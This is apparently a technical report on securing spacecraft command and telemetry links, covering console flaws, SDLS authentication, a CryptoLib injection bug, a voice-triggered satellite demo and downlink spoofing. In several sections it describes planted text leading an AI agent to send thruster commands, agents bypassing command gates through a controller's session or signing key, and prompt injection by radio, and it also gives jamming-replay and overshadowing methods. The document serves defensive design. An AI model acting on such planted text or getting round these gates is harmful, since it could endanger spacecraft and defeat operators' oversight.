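Cycode advises developers to check the sender's identity and permissions on every function that changes something. This requires a named account for each person and program. A shared control-room password would have kept strangers out of AIT-GUI, but the team could not tell from it which controller sent a command and would have to change it whenever somebody left.

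Named accounts would have stopped anyone on the network without a password, but the console would also have needed protection against forged requests. A browser often attaches a user's session to a request automatically, so a hostile website could still have sent requests as that user.

An AI assistant needs its own console account so that it does not act as the controller. The Yamcs privileges discussed earlier show how narrow such an account can be. But if the assistant runs under the controller's login on her computer, it may be able to read her saved passwords or use her open console session, and so bypass the limits on its own account. It should therefore run on its own machine or, if that isn't possible, under a separate operating system account.

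Short-lived permissions limit how long an account can do something dangerous. A controller might have the right to send commands only during a planned satellite contact, and have to request it again for the next one. If the satellite had six ten-minute contacts a day, her account could send commands for one hour in 24, and a thief who stole her session overnight could not use it to send commands.

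The protection is weaker than this figure suggests, because those 60 minutes are the only time a command can reach the satellite. An attack would still have worked if the controller had opened a hostile page during a contact. Expiry helps more against commands that an intruder queues between contacts, and against an AI agent left running after its task is finished. An agent's permission can end with its task and be limited to one kind of command.

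Short-lived permissions work only if users need a real login to renew them. The AIT-GUI console gave a new session to anyone who asked, so an attacker whose session had expired could have got another.

### A second person for critical commands

With two-person approval, one controller submits a critical command and the server holds it. A second controller logs in with her own account and reads the command and its values. The server sends the command only if she approves.

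Requiring a second controller's approval would have helped a good deal with AIT-GUI. A hostile website could still have made the first controller's browser submit a thruster command, but the command would then have waited for approval from someone who had not opened the page. The same applies when planted text misleads an AI assistant into submitting a command.

The second controller needs her own computer. If both controllers approve commands on a shared workstation, a program running on it might be able to use both sessions. As with PHOENIX, an AI agent's approval should not count as one of the two approvals.

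The check is safer on a separate machine between the console and the antenna than on the server, because ward0's test shows that an attacker might take over the server. A check on the server is still better than one in the web page. If the page merely hid the "Send" button until a colleague had approved, an attacker could skip the check by sending a request straight to the server.

AIT-GUI could also run files containing sequences of commands. Approving a file by name is not enough, because somebody could replace its contents afterwards. When the second person approves a file, the system should record a hash, or short fingerprint, of its contents and refuse to run the file if the hash has changed.

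Two-person approval is hard for the small teams that AIT was made for. A university group with one CubeSat may not have two people available for a contact at three in the morning. Two members can approve the night's critical commands the afternoon before, and the group can agree in advance on a few emergency commands that one person may send alone.

### Separate workstations

A separate workstation runs the console and little else. Controllers read email and browse the web on another computer, and nobody installs an AI assistant on the one that can command the spacecraft. Of these controls, a separate workstation would have been the most practical defence against the website attack, because a team could have set one up without waiting for JPL to change the software.

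A team that browses the web on a separate office computer also needs a network rule that blocks that computer from the console. The vulnerable console accepted connections from the whole network, so a hostile page on the office computer could still have sent it a command if that computer had a route to the console.

Separating the control network from the office network is inconvenient because controllers want manuals, chat messages and telemetry side by side, and an AI assistant is most useful where it can read the telemetry. A team can copy telemetry one way, from the control network to the office network, and let the assistant read it there. The assistant then has no connection through which it could send a command, although it can still give a controller bad advice.

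### Logs that an intruder cannot rewrite

Cycode advises anyone who ran an exposed console to review its command and sequence history, but that review may not identify who sent a command. Paganini (2026) points out in *Critical Flaw in NASA/JPL Open-Source Spacecraft Command Software Allowed Unauthenticated Command Execution* that a request without a login leaves no trace of which user made it. A log might record the network address, but if a website triggered the command, that would be the address of the controller's own computer.

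AIT's component for recording data streams also let unauthenticated users add data to files outside its log folder, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-47731* (2026). An intruder who could reach the component might have been able to insert false entries into a command history, depending on where the mission kept that file.

One defence is to chain the entries together. The software computes a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

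hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is a hash function. If someone changes or removes an old entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. An intruder who controls the machine could recompute them all, so the software has to send each new fingerprint to another computer that the intruder cannot alter.

With a log like this, a team could have established which commands AIT-GUI had passed on and when, and, if the console had named accounts, which account had sent each one. The log would not have blocked any commands. Many spacecraft include a count of accepted commands in their telemetry, which the team could have compared with the log. If the spacecraft has accepted more commands than the log contains, either the log is incomplete or somebody has sent commands by another route.

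## Authenticating commands on the radio link: CryptoLib and a satellite that obeyed a spoken phrase

The authentication code on the radio link is meant to stop outsiders with their own transmitters. It would not have stopped a stranger who reached an AIT-GUI console, because the operator's own equipment would have added the code to the stranger's commands. The code depends on a secret key, so the operator has to control both the key and every program that can use it.

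In 2025 an AI tool found a flaw in CryptoLib, the NASA library that secures the radio link. In July 2026 a European satellite started a computer game after recognising a phrase spoken by radio amateurs, apparently without checking who they were.

### The fields that SDLS adds to a frame

Space Data Link Security (SDLS) is the international standard for authenticating and encrypting frames on a space link. It comes from CCSDS, a committee of space agencies that sets common data formats. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2021), a draft of the edition that followed in July 2022, describes a header before the frame's data and a trailer after it. Missions choose their own algorithms and can use authentication, encryption or both.

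The sender and receiver first need a security association, a shared set of parameters that includes the key, the length of each field and the rules for sequence numbers. Engineers can load it before launch or create it during the mission. A spacecraft can have several associations, such as ones with different keys for different virtual channels, which are separate streams of frames on one radio link.

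Each frame then carries some or all of the fields below. In the open-source implementation documented in Docs.rs' *spacedls 0.4.0*, the index is two bytes long and the other fields have adjustable lengths.

| Field | Content | What the receiver does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Security parameter index | The number of the security association | Looks up the key and the rules |
| Initialisation value | A starting value for the algorithm | Uses it to decrypt the data or check the code |
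| Sequence number | A counter that rises by one with each frame | Rejects old frames |
| Pad length | The number of filler bytes | Removes them |
| Message authentication code (MAC), in the trailer | A short value computed with the key | Computes its own and compares the two |

If an algorithm uses a steadily rising initialisation value, that value can also act as the sequence number, so a frame doesn't need both.

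In simplified form, the sender computes the code t like this:

t = MAC_K(frame header ‖ index ‖ sequence number ‖ data)

Here K is the secret key and ‖ joins the fields. The spacecraft, which has the same key, repeats the calculation on the frame it received and discards the frame if the result differs from the code in the trailer. A random guess at a 128-bit code succeeds about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts, so attackers have more to gain from looking for the key or a way to use it.

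The sender and receiver can agree to treat some frame header bits as zeros in this calculation, so anyone could change those bits without affecting the authentication code. CCSDS does not allow this for the index, the sequence number, the virtual channel number or the data. An attacker therefore can't change "heater off" to "heater on", or move a valid frame to another channel, without invalidating the code.

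### Four frames and a window of ten

The code alone does not prevent replay, in which an attacker records a genuine frame and sends it again. As with a signed mission in AuthGuard-R, the copy is still valid, so the receiver has to recognise it by its sequence number.

Suppose that a satellite last accepted frame 1,000 and has a window of 10. It accepts a frame only if the code is correct and the number is between 1 and 10 above the last one it accepted. These frames then arrive in order:

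| Frame | Number | Code | Result | Last accepted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine heater command | 1,001 | Correct | Accepted | 1,001 |
| The next command, altered on the way | 1,002 | Wrong | Discarded | 1,001 |
| A recording of the heater command | 1,001 | Correct | Discarded as old | 1,001 |
| A genuine command, 49 ahead | 1,050 | Correct | Discarded as too distant | 1,001 |

The attacker cannot make the recording valid by changing its number to 1,002, because the authentication code covers the number. The radio would still accept a genuine frame numbered 1,005 if it had missed the three before it. According to ESA's catalogue of threats to space systems, these sequence numbers are a defence against recorded commands and can also help detect unauthorised messages.

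If the window is too narrow, the satellite can reject its own operator's commands, as with frame 1,050. When a controller sends dozens of commands while the antenna points the wrong way, the counter on the ground advances but the satellite's does not, so later commands can fall outside the window. CCSDS therefore wants missions to choose the window size according to the delays and gaps they expect.

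Turning the ground counter back to 1,001 would restore contact, but the ground would then reuse numbers for different frames. If the number is also the initialisation value for AES-GCM, a common algorithm, repeating it under the same key can give an eavesdropper enough information to forge authentication codes. Changing to a reserve key avoids this, if the satellite can still receive the order to change.

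The window also fails to stop a frame that the satellite never received the first time. An attacker could jam the satellite's receiver while recording a thruster command numbered 1,002. An hour later, the satellite would accept the recording if no frame with a higher number had arrived since. The operator can prevent this by sending a harmless command with a higher number or by putting an expiry time in the thruster command.

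The satellite must also keep its last number when its computer restarts. If it went back to 990, recordings of frames 991 to 1,000 would become valid again, and the attacker could replay them in order, followed by every later frame. A counter that reaches its maximum and returns to zero causes the same problem unless the mission has changed the key. CCSDS lets each mission decide how to handle that case.

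### The same protection for telemetry

SDLS can also authenticate telemetry, in which case the spacecraft adds the code and the ground software checks it. ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems — Space data link security protocol* (2016), the first edition of SDLS as an ISO standard, covers both commands and telemetry. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024), a report that explains the standard, includes a basic configuration for each, with authentication for commands and both authentication and encryption for telemetry.

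With this protection, the ground software would reject a battery reading from a stranger's transmitter. It would not detect a sensor that gave a wrong value before the spacecraft computed the authentication code, or a calibration curve that somebody changed on the ground afterwards.

CCSDS always excludes the operational control field from the authentication code. This field typically carries the receiver's report of the last command frame it accepted, so someone who can alter telemetry on its way down could change that report even if the temperatures and voltages sent with it were authenticated. Controllers should confirm an important command from the authenticated part of telemetry, such as the onboard software's report that it carried the command out.

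There is little evidence on how many missions use SDLS. *scsp URI and SCSP* (2026), a proposal for a new command protocol, describes many older, commercial and small satellites as sending frames without encryption or authentication, unlike established defence and agency missions. It gives no count, and it uses this gap as part of its case for the new protocol.

In 2023, Johannes Willbold, Thorsten Holz and colleagues in Germany examined the software of three satellites and surveyed 19 developers. As SoylentNews recounts, only a few reported encrypting their links or using authentication to ensure that only the ground station could communicate with the satellite. Many relied on outsiders not having the documentation. The answers of 19 anonymous volunteers can't establish an industry rate, and the question did not separate commands from telemetry. There seems to be no published figure for how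 many missions authenticate telemetry, so the operator of an AI monitoring tool has to check whether each spacecraft does.

### A valid code does not show intent

A correct MAC shows only that somebody with access to the key produced the frame, not who that was or whether the operator wanted the command.

On the ground, a mission may keep the key in a signing service, a separate program or device that computes codes for other software. (A MAC is not strictly a signature, since the receiver holds the same key and could have produced it.) The service might put the key in tamper-resistant hardware to prevent copying, because a thief with a copied key could command the satellite from any suitable antenna until the operator changed the key. But an intruder who can send requests to the service can get valid codes from it without copying the key.

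The same is true of an AI system. Suppose an agent is authorized to release commands, and planted text leads it to send one that fires a thruster. The signing service computes the authentication code and the sequence number is the next in line, so the command passes every check SDLS can make and the spacecraft accepts the frame.

More cryptography helps only if it records a separate decision to approve a command. *scsp URI and SCSP* proposes adding digital signatures and an authorisation policy to commands. The signed commands could travel inside SDLS-protected frames. Signatures could identify which controller or program approved a command, which a shared key cannot do. But if the AI could use a controller's signing key, its commands would carry that controller's valid signature.

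### Where the gate and the key should stand

The command gate should therefore come before the signing service, and the AI should have no route around it. A suitable path has four steps:

1. The AI submits its proposal to the gate.
2. The gate decodes the finished packet, applies its rules and obtains human approval where the rules require it. It then signs the exact bytes it has approved.
3. The signing service verifies the gate's signature, puts the packet into a frame, and adds the sequence number and the MAC.
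4. The ground station transmits the frame unchanged.

A gate placed after the MAC is added could not correct a command, because any change would invalidate the MAC. It could still block the frame, but an authenticated copy would already exist, and another antenna could transmit it. Placing the gate before the MAC also means the station never needs the key, which matters if someone else owns the station.

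It would be simpler for the signing service to accept any request from the gate's machine, but every program on that machine could then obtain a valid code. Checking a signature on each packet also lets the service reject requests from a compromised program between the gate and itself. The gate's signing key needs the same protection as the key for the radio link, and should be out of reach of any AI agent.

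Operators often need a second route for emergencies, such as a backup control centre with its own copy of the key. If an AI agent can use that route, it can bypass the gate. The operator can test for this by sending a signing request from every machine that should be refused, including the agent's. After each pass, the operator can also compare the number of frames the service signed with the number the gate approved.

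Separate security associations could limit the damage further. A mission could send routine commands on one virtual channel, and thruster firings, software uploads and key changes on another with its own key. The signing service for the second key would require two people. Because the MAC always covers the channel number, an attacker with access only to the routine key could not produce a valid frame for the other channel. The flight software would also have to refuse a thruster command that arrived on the routine channel. This arrangement is an inference from the standard's design, and CCSDS does not require it.

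### The flaw in CryptoLib's key-server login

CryptoLib implements SDLS for ground stations and for spacecraft that run core Flight System (cFS), NASA's reusable flight software. NIST's *CVE-2025-59534 Detail* (2025) describes a "command injection" flaw in versions before 1.4.2. Here "command" means an instruction to the operating system of the computer running CryptoLib, not a telecommand to a spacecraft.

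The flaw was in the code that connects CryptoLib to a key management centre, in a function that logs in to other services with Kerberos, a common login system for organisations. The function put a user name and the location of a credentials file, both taken from the settings, into a line of text that it passed to the shell, the program that interprets typed instructions. Because some punctuation marks start a new instruction in the shell, anyone who could set either value could add their own instructions, which would run with CryptoLib's permissions.

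*Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)*, by AISLE, the company that found the flaw, traces it to code that a JPL developer added on 15 September 2022. The flaw went undetected for three years through reviews, tests and a reorganisation of the code. AISLE says this was because the dangerous line came together only after the settings had passed through several files, each of which looked harmless alone.

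AISLE's AI tool follows data across files in this way. AISLE researcher Luigino Camastra chose CryptoLib as a target, and the tool then ran without further help, according to the company. Camastra reported the flaw on 19 September 2025. Donovan Ice, who maintains CryptoLib, proposed a fix the same day, and version 1.4.2 came out on 22 September.

The repaired function starts the login program directly and passes it the user name as data, so the shell never interprets the name. CryptoLib now also rejects names and file locations that contain unexpected characters. Both changes address the mistake of mixing data with instructions, which also makes prompt injection possible. A language model has no equivalent of the first repair, because it reads instructions and data as the same kind of text.

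### How close this came to a spacecraft takeover

AISLE calls the flaw critical and writes that it could have let attackers inject false telemetry and potentially affect the systems that send commands. Space.com's *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew* goes further and claims that an attacker could "remotely hijack the spacecraft". It later adds that an attacker would have needed local access at some point.

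AISLE itself scores the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10, which is high but not critical. The score assumes an attacker who already has access to the computer and an account with some privileges, and a stranger with a radio transmitter has neither. Someone then has to configure the login with the harmful values, and the software has to use that login.

The attacker would also have needed a mission that used this login. AISLE writes that CryptoLib protected several missions during those three years, but names none that used the affected function. Its references to Mars rovers concern the SDLS standard, which a spacecraft can follow using different software. AISLE reports no known exploitation.

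The flaw could have let a person with permission to edit one settings file escalate their privileges and run programs as CryptoLib, next to its connection with the key server. If the server trusted that connection, those programs might have obtained valid codes for commands that no gate had approved. This is an inference, and the attacker would still have needed a suitable command and a route to an antenna. A key server that checked the gate's signature on every packet would have helped in this situation.

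The right to edit these settings, like Yamcs's management privileges, can give an AI agent more power than it seems to. On a vulnerable version, planted text could have made an agent write a harmful user name into them, and the next login would have run the attacker's program. Nobody has reported such a case. Version 1.4.2 prevents this attack, but the settings of a machine that can request MACs remain privileged because they determine which server, key and account the software uses.

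According to AISLE's timeline, Ice repaired the flaw and Camastra reviewed the repair, although the Space.com headline credits AI with both finding and fixing it. AISLE sells the tool, but the flaw's public record and quick repair support the company's main claim that the tool found a real mistake.

GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-46672, in which CryptoLib before version 1.3.2 did not check whether a cryptographic step in over-the-air rekeying had succeeded. Rekeying replaces the spacecraft's keys by radio, so a mistake there could affect who controls the spacecraft. The entry mentions potential hijacking, but the severity scores differ. MITRE, which assigned the CVE number, gave the flaw 3.5, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 8.8.

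VisionSpace, which also reported the Yamcs and OpenC3 COSMOS findings, found up to seven flaws in CryptoLib, depending on the version. Numerama's *Comment pirater un satellite* reports that developers have fixed all of them and notes that VisionSpace sells security services. The flaws matter for authentication because a receiver has to read part of a frame before it can check the authentication code. Someone without a key can therefore exploit a programming error in the software that reads that part.

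### A phrase from an Oslo rooftop

OPS-SAT PRETTY is a 4.6-kilogram CubeSat launched in 2023 to measure ice, sea level and radiation. According to ESA's *OPS-SAT PRETTY*, the satellite joined the agency's programme for outside experiments in 2025, after completing its original mission. On 27 July 2026, members of an Oslo radio club spoke to it over an amateur radio band, and it started the 1993 computer game Doom. Tanagra Space, which led the experiment with ESA and Graz University of Technology, considers this the first time a satellite has acted on speech, though no independent body has confirmed the claim.

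Tom's Hardware's *Orbiting ESA satellite plays Doom after receiving voice commands* gives the most detail. The club used a commercial radio of about 80 watts and an antenna that a member pointed by hand. On board, a software-defined radio recovered the audio, and a 27-megabyte speech recognition model turned it into text. A separate program searched the text for the trigger phrase. The satellite then launched the game and sent down a "postcard" containing an image, the transcript and technical data. Centrum.cz's *Doom už běží i ve vesmíru* adds that this was a prepared demonstration, so nobody played the game from the ground.

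The team made seven runs, starting in April with a group in Poland. In earlier runs, noise drowned out the speech because the receiver let in about 170 kilohertz of spectrum for a voice signal that needed only a few. The team corrected this with new software for the satellite. In the morning run on 27 July, the club transmitted a synthetic voice in a loop, and three of six recordings triggered the game. In the evening a person spoke, and one of five usable recordings triggered it. The signals reached the ESA spacecraft from what the team called its "tiny ground station" (Howell, 2026, *Yes, it runs 'Doom'*). Media Drum World's *Doom in orbit* (2026) repeats a figure of six failed attempts, which conflicts with the successful morning run.

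### What stood in for authentication

None of the accounts that quote the experimenters mentions a check on the speaker, and the published details suggest that there wasn't one. The operator began with the club's call sign, LA4O, but only because the law requires radio amateurs to identify themselves. The satellite transcribed the whole message as "AND FAR BRIEFLY PLAYING DOOM STEAM DOOM PRECIPATED". That text contains no recognisable call sign, so the match cannot have required one. The software also accepted both a synthetic voice and a human one, so it cannot have depended on a particular voice.

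A single "DOOM" in the transcript was enough to trigger the program, and in the morning run it also accepted near misses such as "PLAY DOON". This loose matching made the experiment possible through heavy noise, but it also made the program easier for anyone else to trigger. The phrase was not secret, and the morning's loop was in effect a replay, because the club sent the same audio repeatedly and the satellite had no rule for rejecting it.

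In *Someone Told a Satellite to Play Doom. It Obeyed*, Myle describes a satellite that compared poor-quality speech with a limited vocabulary, without any general understanding of language. The risk was small because the model only produced text, and fixed software outside it connected the trigger to a single action, starting Doom, which used some computing time and a little of the downlink. A stranger with similar equipment could probably have started Doom while the experiment was running, but could have done nothing else through it.

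SDLS checks the sender's key and then passes on any command, including a thruster firing. PRETTY's matching program could not identify the sender, but it could start only a game. For a spacecraft that does more than run experiments, an operator would want both the key check and a limit on what a command can do.

ESA also lists the satellite's own command radio separately from the payload radio and the computer that runs experiments. This separation helps, but it doesn't by itself make an experiment harmless. ESA's *OPS-SAT PRETTY Payloads* invites experimenters to contact the team if they want to use the attitude control system, and an approved experiment with that access could turn the satellite.

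The earlier satellite OPS-SAT-1 shows how far an experiment computer's access can extend. ESA's *ops sat* explains that its payload could take over the entire satellite, while the basic systems monitored it and could take back control. In a 2023 test that ESA allowed, a Thales team started with an experimenter's ordinary rights and gained access to the attitude control and the camera. 20minutos' *Logran 'hackear' y tomar el control total de un satélite* reports that the team also altered images before they reached the ground and hid its activity. ESA kept control of the satellite throughout. A voice interface on such a computer would be safe only if the speech software had fewer rights than an ordinary experiment.

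The danger would grow if a language model replaced the fixed match. A model that chose freely among the satellite's functions would treat speech from any transmitter as a possible instruction, which would allow prompt injection by radio. PRETTY had no such model. An operator could keep the convenience of speech by letting the model select from a short list of reversible actions and requiring an authenticated SDLS frame for everything else. Myle likewise argues that authentication and replay protection would need rigorous validation before any operational use.

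Some uses of the technology rule out authentication. In *An Amateur Radio Operator Told a Satellite to Play ‘Doom,’* Rabie reports a suggestion by Georges Labrèche, the founder of Tanagra Space, that satellites could one day pick up mayday calls. A sailor in distress has no key, so the satellite would have to accept calls from strangers, including false calls and recordings of old ones. It could safely pass the audio and an approximate position to a rescue centre, where a person would decide whether to send help.

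## False telemetry by radio: spoofed satellite downlinks

If a satellite does not authenticate its downlink, an attacker near the ground station's antenna can get the station to accept false data by transmitting it in the same format, with enough power to override the satellite's own signal. Security researchers call this overshadowing. In 2023, a team at the University of Oxford studied how it could affect NASA's fire maps.

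### False fires in NASA's software

*Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) studies Terra and Aqua, two NASA satellites launched in 1999 and 2002. Both carry MODIS, an instrument that measures visible and infrared light, and NASA's software searches the infrared readings for hot spots that could be fires. The results feed FIRMS, which sends fire alerts to users in more than 160 countries. The satellites transmit the data without encryption or authentication so that scientists can set up their own receiving stations. There were 168 such stations at the time.

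To change the fire map, an attacker would need to send a signal that overpowers the satellite's at the dish and matches the format the receiver expects. The false image would also have to pass the software's checks. The software locates each reading by matching the visible image to a terrain map, so altering real data is the easiest approach. A false fire must be hotter than its surroundings and cannot be in water. Hiding a fire is simpler because the attacker only has to smooth out the hot spots.

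The team tested only the processing of false data. They changed the infrared readings in archived MODIS data of California from 2015, when fires were burning, and fed the result into the software NASA uses. The software marked fires that had never existed and missed real ones, and it crashed when given malformed data.

Salkield and colleagues fed the altered data into the software as if a radio had already received it, without transmitting anything. They left trials with real dishes to future work. The experiment therefore shows that the software would accept forged data, but not that a forged signal can get past a tracking dish.

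It is also uncertain how many users would see a false fire. Terra and Aqua can send data straight to local stations or through NASA's relay satellites, so an attack on one local station would presumably affect only the maps made from that station's data. FIRMS also uses a third satellite, Suomi NPP, whose data might still show a fire that an attacker had hidden in the data from Terra and Aqua.

### What carries over to spacecraft telemetry

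Salkield and colleagues tested MODIS images, which are payload data, rather than telemetry about the spacecraft itself, but the radio problem is the same. Mission control software that does not authenticate frames would decode a false battery voltage as readily as NASA's software decoded data showing a false fire.

Telemetry is probably harder to forge convincingly than MODIS data. NASA publishes the MODIS format and years of data, while many operators don't publish their telemetry formats. An attacker would have to record the downlink and work out what the numbers mean. Controllers also send commands during a contact, and an earlier recording can't show the results of those commands.

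But the consequences can be worse, because controllers who believe false telemetry can damage the satellite with their own commands, as in the battery heater example.

Operators have reported radio interference, but these reports are not evidence that anyone has forged a downlink in this way, because interference can ruin data without replacing it. Via Satellite (2024) quotes Frank Backes, chief executive of the radar imaging company Capella Space, as saying the company had seen interference with its imaging data. Other operators reported interference over conflict zones.

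### How a nearby transmitter can win

Engineers compare radio powers in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. In free space, the received power falls with the square of the distance. A transmitter 1 km from the antenna therefore has this advantage over a satellite 800 km away:

20 × log₁₀(800 / 1) ≈ 58 dB

If both radiate the same power towards the antenna, the nearby signal arrives about 640,000 times stronger. A dish removes most of this advantage, because it is far more sensitive in the direction it points than to the side. Suppose it rejects the attacker's signal by 50 dB, a factor of 100,000, compared with the satellite's. The attacker is still ahead:

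58 − 50 = 8 dB

That is about six times the satellite's power. To find out whether such a lead is enough, Salkield, Szakály and colleagues (2023), in *Satellite Spoofing from A to Z*, use this condition:

Pₐ > Pᵥ + β + ΔG

Here Pₐ is the power of the attacker's signal at the antenna, Pᵥ is the power of the satellite's signal there, ΔG is how much the dish suppresses the attacker's signal relative to the satellite's, and β is how much stronger the attacker's signal must still be after that suppression, all in decibels.

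The value of β depends on how the signal encodes data. Terra and Aqua use QPSK, in which each symbol is one of four points on a circle. The satellite's signal shifts the attacker's points, and the receiver misreads any point that moves more than halfway to its neighbour, a distance of r/√2 on a circle of radius r. The attacker's circle must therefore be at least √2 times as large as the satellite's, which takes twice the power, or 3 dB. At the highest noise level at which a station could still receive the satellite, β rises to 13.6 dB.

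| Rejection by the dish | Attacker's lead at equal radiated power | Enough for QPSK? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 dB | 44 dB | Yes |
| 30 dB | 28 dB | Yes |
| 50 dB | 8 dB | Only if there is little noise |
| 60 dB | −2 dB | No |

The Oxford team measured about 14 dB of rejection for a large rooftop dish in a side lobe, an off-axis direction where a dish is relatively sensitive. They estimated that the dish could realistically achieve at most 30 dB, so the 50 dB in the example favours the defender.

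Denser encodings are harder to overshadow. An attacker's signal must be 26.5 dB stronger than the satellite's to overshadow 256-QAM, which carries eight bits per symbol, even without noise, whereas BPSK, which carries one, requires almost no lead. Operators often choose simple encodings for telemetry so that they can still receive it when a satellite is in trouble, but this also makes it easier to overshadow. Error-correcting codes help the attacker too, because they correct errors in whichever signal the receiver is decoding.

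The calculation leaves out hills and buildings, which can block the attacker's signal or reflect it into the dish. It also assumes that the satellite is overhead. At ten degrees above the horizon, the same satellite is about 2,400 km away, which gives the attacker another 9 dB. The 50 dB rejection would also vary, because the dish's side lobes turn as it tracks the satellite, so a stationary attacker might overpower the satellite's signal for only part of a pass. The attacker's signal also has to capture the receiver, which may already be locked onto the satellite.

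Salkield and colleagues concluded that an attacker 1 km away could overshadow nearly all the systems they evaluated, using equipment costing about $2,000 or less. They measured antennas in the amateur radio bands, simulated the encodings and estimated the satellites' power from public information. They did not overshadow a working satellite link.

### What each check proves

Authentication is the best defence, but some satellites lack working authentication. *Sticky Fingers* (2024) gives three examples: MODIS data is open by design, somebody leaked the keys of the Korean satellite GEO-KOMPSAT-2A, and COMS-1, another Korean satellite, has broken cryptography. Operators can still authenticate open data, but a digital signature suits it better than a MAC, because every user given the key to check a MAC could also forge one.

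Other checks can supplement a MAC or partly make up for its absence:

| Check | What a pass shows | Who can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| MAC and sequence number on each frame | A key holder produced the frame, and it is not an old copy | Someone with malicious software on board |
| Transmitter fingerprint | The signal resembles earlier ones from the same transmitter | Someone with a high-end signal generator |
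| Doppler shift | The frequency changes as the orbit predicts | Someone who calculates the shift and imitates it |
| Arrival times at several sites | The signal's direction fits the satellite's position | Someone with precisely timed transmitters near every site |
| Data from a second site | Both sites received the same data | Someone with a transmitter near each site |
| Response to a harmless command | Part of the telemetry is newer than the command | Someone who copies the real response into false frames |

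An intruder inside the ground network can defeat all of these checks by changing the readings afterwards. An operator who stores the original frames with their MACs can check the frames again later.

An attacker can replay recorded frames without knowing their format. As on the command link, sequence numbers expose old copies but may not stop a frame that the attacker blocked and then delivers late. A time stamp inside the authenticated frame would reveal the delay.

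Malicious software on board is harder to detect than a spoofed downlink. *Silent Subversion* (2026) describes SOLO, a hidden program that suppressed a satellite's star tracker and sent false readings in its place. The mission control system COSMOS displayed 24 of the false packets as ordinary star tracker telemetry. If the satellite had then added a message authentication code (MAC) to the frames, the MAC would have been valid.

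### Recognising a transmitter by its imperfections

Small differences in components make each transmitter distort its signal in a slightly different way. Software can learn to recognise these distortions as a fingerprint, which requires no change to the satellite.

Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Watch This Space*, built a fingerprinting system called SatIQ for Iridium, a constellation of 66 communications satellites. They recorded 1.7 million messages, all of which begin with the same header, so differences between the recorded headers come from the transmitter or the radio path. A neural network turns each header into a list of numbers, and SatIQ calculates the distance between two such lists, u and v:

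d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

SatIQ compares a new message with stored reference messages and accepts it if its average distance from them is below a threshold. A small distance suggests that the messages came from the same transmitter.

To test the system, the team replayed recorded messages through a software-defined radio connected to the receiver by cable. With 32 reference messages, SatIQ had an equal error rate of 12%, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly rejected 12% of genuine messages and wrongly accepted 12% of replayed ones. Other thresholds trade one error for the other:

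| Genuine messages accepted | Replayed messages accepted |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82% |
| 95% | 31% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 67% | 1% |

These rates are too high for judging single messages. If a station received 10,000 genuine messages and 10 replayed ones, the 90% setting would reject about 1,000 of the genuine messages and eight or nine of the replayed ones, so nearly every alarm would be false. Averaging over many messages should help, because an attacker usually has to fake more than one.

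The cable made the attacker's job easier than a real radio path would. But the researchers did not try to defend against an attacker with a high-end signal generator, which they estimated would cost at least $60,000. Performance also fell when they compared new messages with references more than two weeks old, so an operator has to replace the references periodically.

In *SATversary* (2025), Smailes, Köhler and colleagues later attacked SatIQ, their own system, by training a neural network to cancel the traces of the attacker's transmitter. This raised SatIQ's equal error rate from 26% to 40% on a simulated clear radio path, where 50% would be guessing, but made almost no difference on a path with many reflections. These tests compared single pairs of messages, so the rates are not directly comparable with the earlier 12%.

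The same paper describes two easier ways to undermine fingerprinting. Carefully designed interference at no more than a thousandth of the satellite's power made SatIQ reject half of the genuine messages. If an operator automatically discards rejected frames, an attacker could therefore use this interference to cut off telemetry. An attacker could also gradually shift the stored references until SatIQ accepted the wrong transmitter. The operator can prevent this by confirming new references through another method and not letting incoming messages trigger updates.

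The attack network also produced a new detector, which needs training data from only one satellite transmitter. Its equal error rate was 0.4% against the type of radio used in training, even when the team swapped the units. The rate was 15.9% on the older SatIQ recordings, which came from a type of radio not used in training, while SatIQ itself had a rate of 7.7%. An operator with a single satellite could use this detector, but should train it on many kinds of radio first.

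In *IriSig-Spoof*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the tests over the air instead of through cables. They transmitted false Iridium messages indoors and outdoors, including from 25 and 50 metres away, and collected 5.17 million genuine messages over 32 days. Their best model averaged 97.75% accuracy when identifying satellites on later days. But they found that a detector almost perfect in familiar surroundings could rank false signals as more genuine than real ones in a new place.

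This is evidence that receivers pick up false satellite messages over the air. Iridium receivers use small antennas that are sensitive in most directions, so it does not show whether Firefly would work against a dish. Guo and colleagues also excluded attacks that replace a particular satellite message at the moment it arrives.

### Checking frequency, timing and a second site

A satellite's motion raises the frequency a ground station receives as the satellite approaches and lowers it as the satellite leaves. This Doppler shift equals the transmitted frequency times the satellite's speed towards the station, divided by the speed of light. For a satellite 800 km up that transmits at 8.1 GHz, the shift falls from about +180 kHz to −180 kHz over a pass from horizon to horizon.

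A signal from a stationary transmitter lacks the changing Doppler shift of a real satellite pass unless the attacker adds it. A raw recording of an earlier pass contains that pass's shift, which usually differs from the current one. But anyone can calculate the correct shift from public orbit data, so this check mainly catches attackers who haven't prepared.

Arrival times are harder to fake. Radio waves travel 300 km in a millisecond, so if the satellite is 300 km closer to one station than to another, its signal should reach the closer station one millisecond earlier. A transmitter beside the first station would normally be below the horizon at the second. To fool both stations, the attacker would need another transmitter near the second and would have to match the expected time difference.

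Comparing the data is simpler because it does not require such accurate clocks. Two stations receive the same frames, and software compares the fingerprints of the two copies of each frame. If an attacker overshadows only one station, the copies differ. Bad weather can also cause frames to be lost, so the software should distinguish a lost frame from one that arrived intact with different contents.

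The second site must have the satellite in view at the same time as the first, unless the satellite sends its stored data twice. The second site also needs a separate route to the control centre, because an intruder on a server that handles both stations' data can make the two copies match.

### A harmless command as a test

Controllers can also test whether telemetry is current. If the satellite has an unused memory location whose value appears in telemetry, the operator can use an authenticated command to write a random 16-bit number there at the start of a contact, then wait for it to come back. An old recording would contain the right number by chance only once in 65,536 attempts on average. This test is an inference from how the command loop works, and published trials are hard to find.

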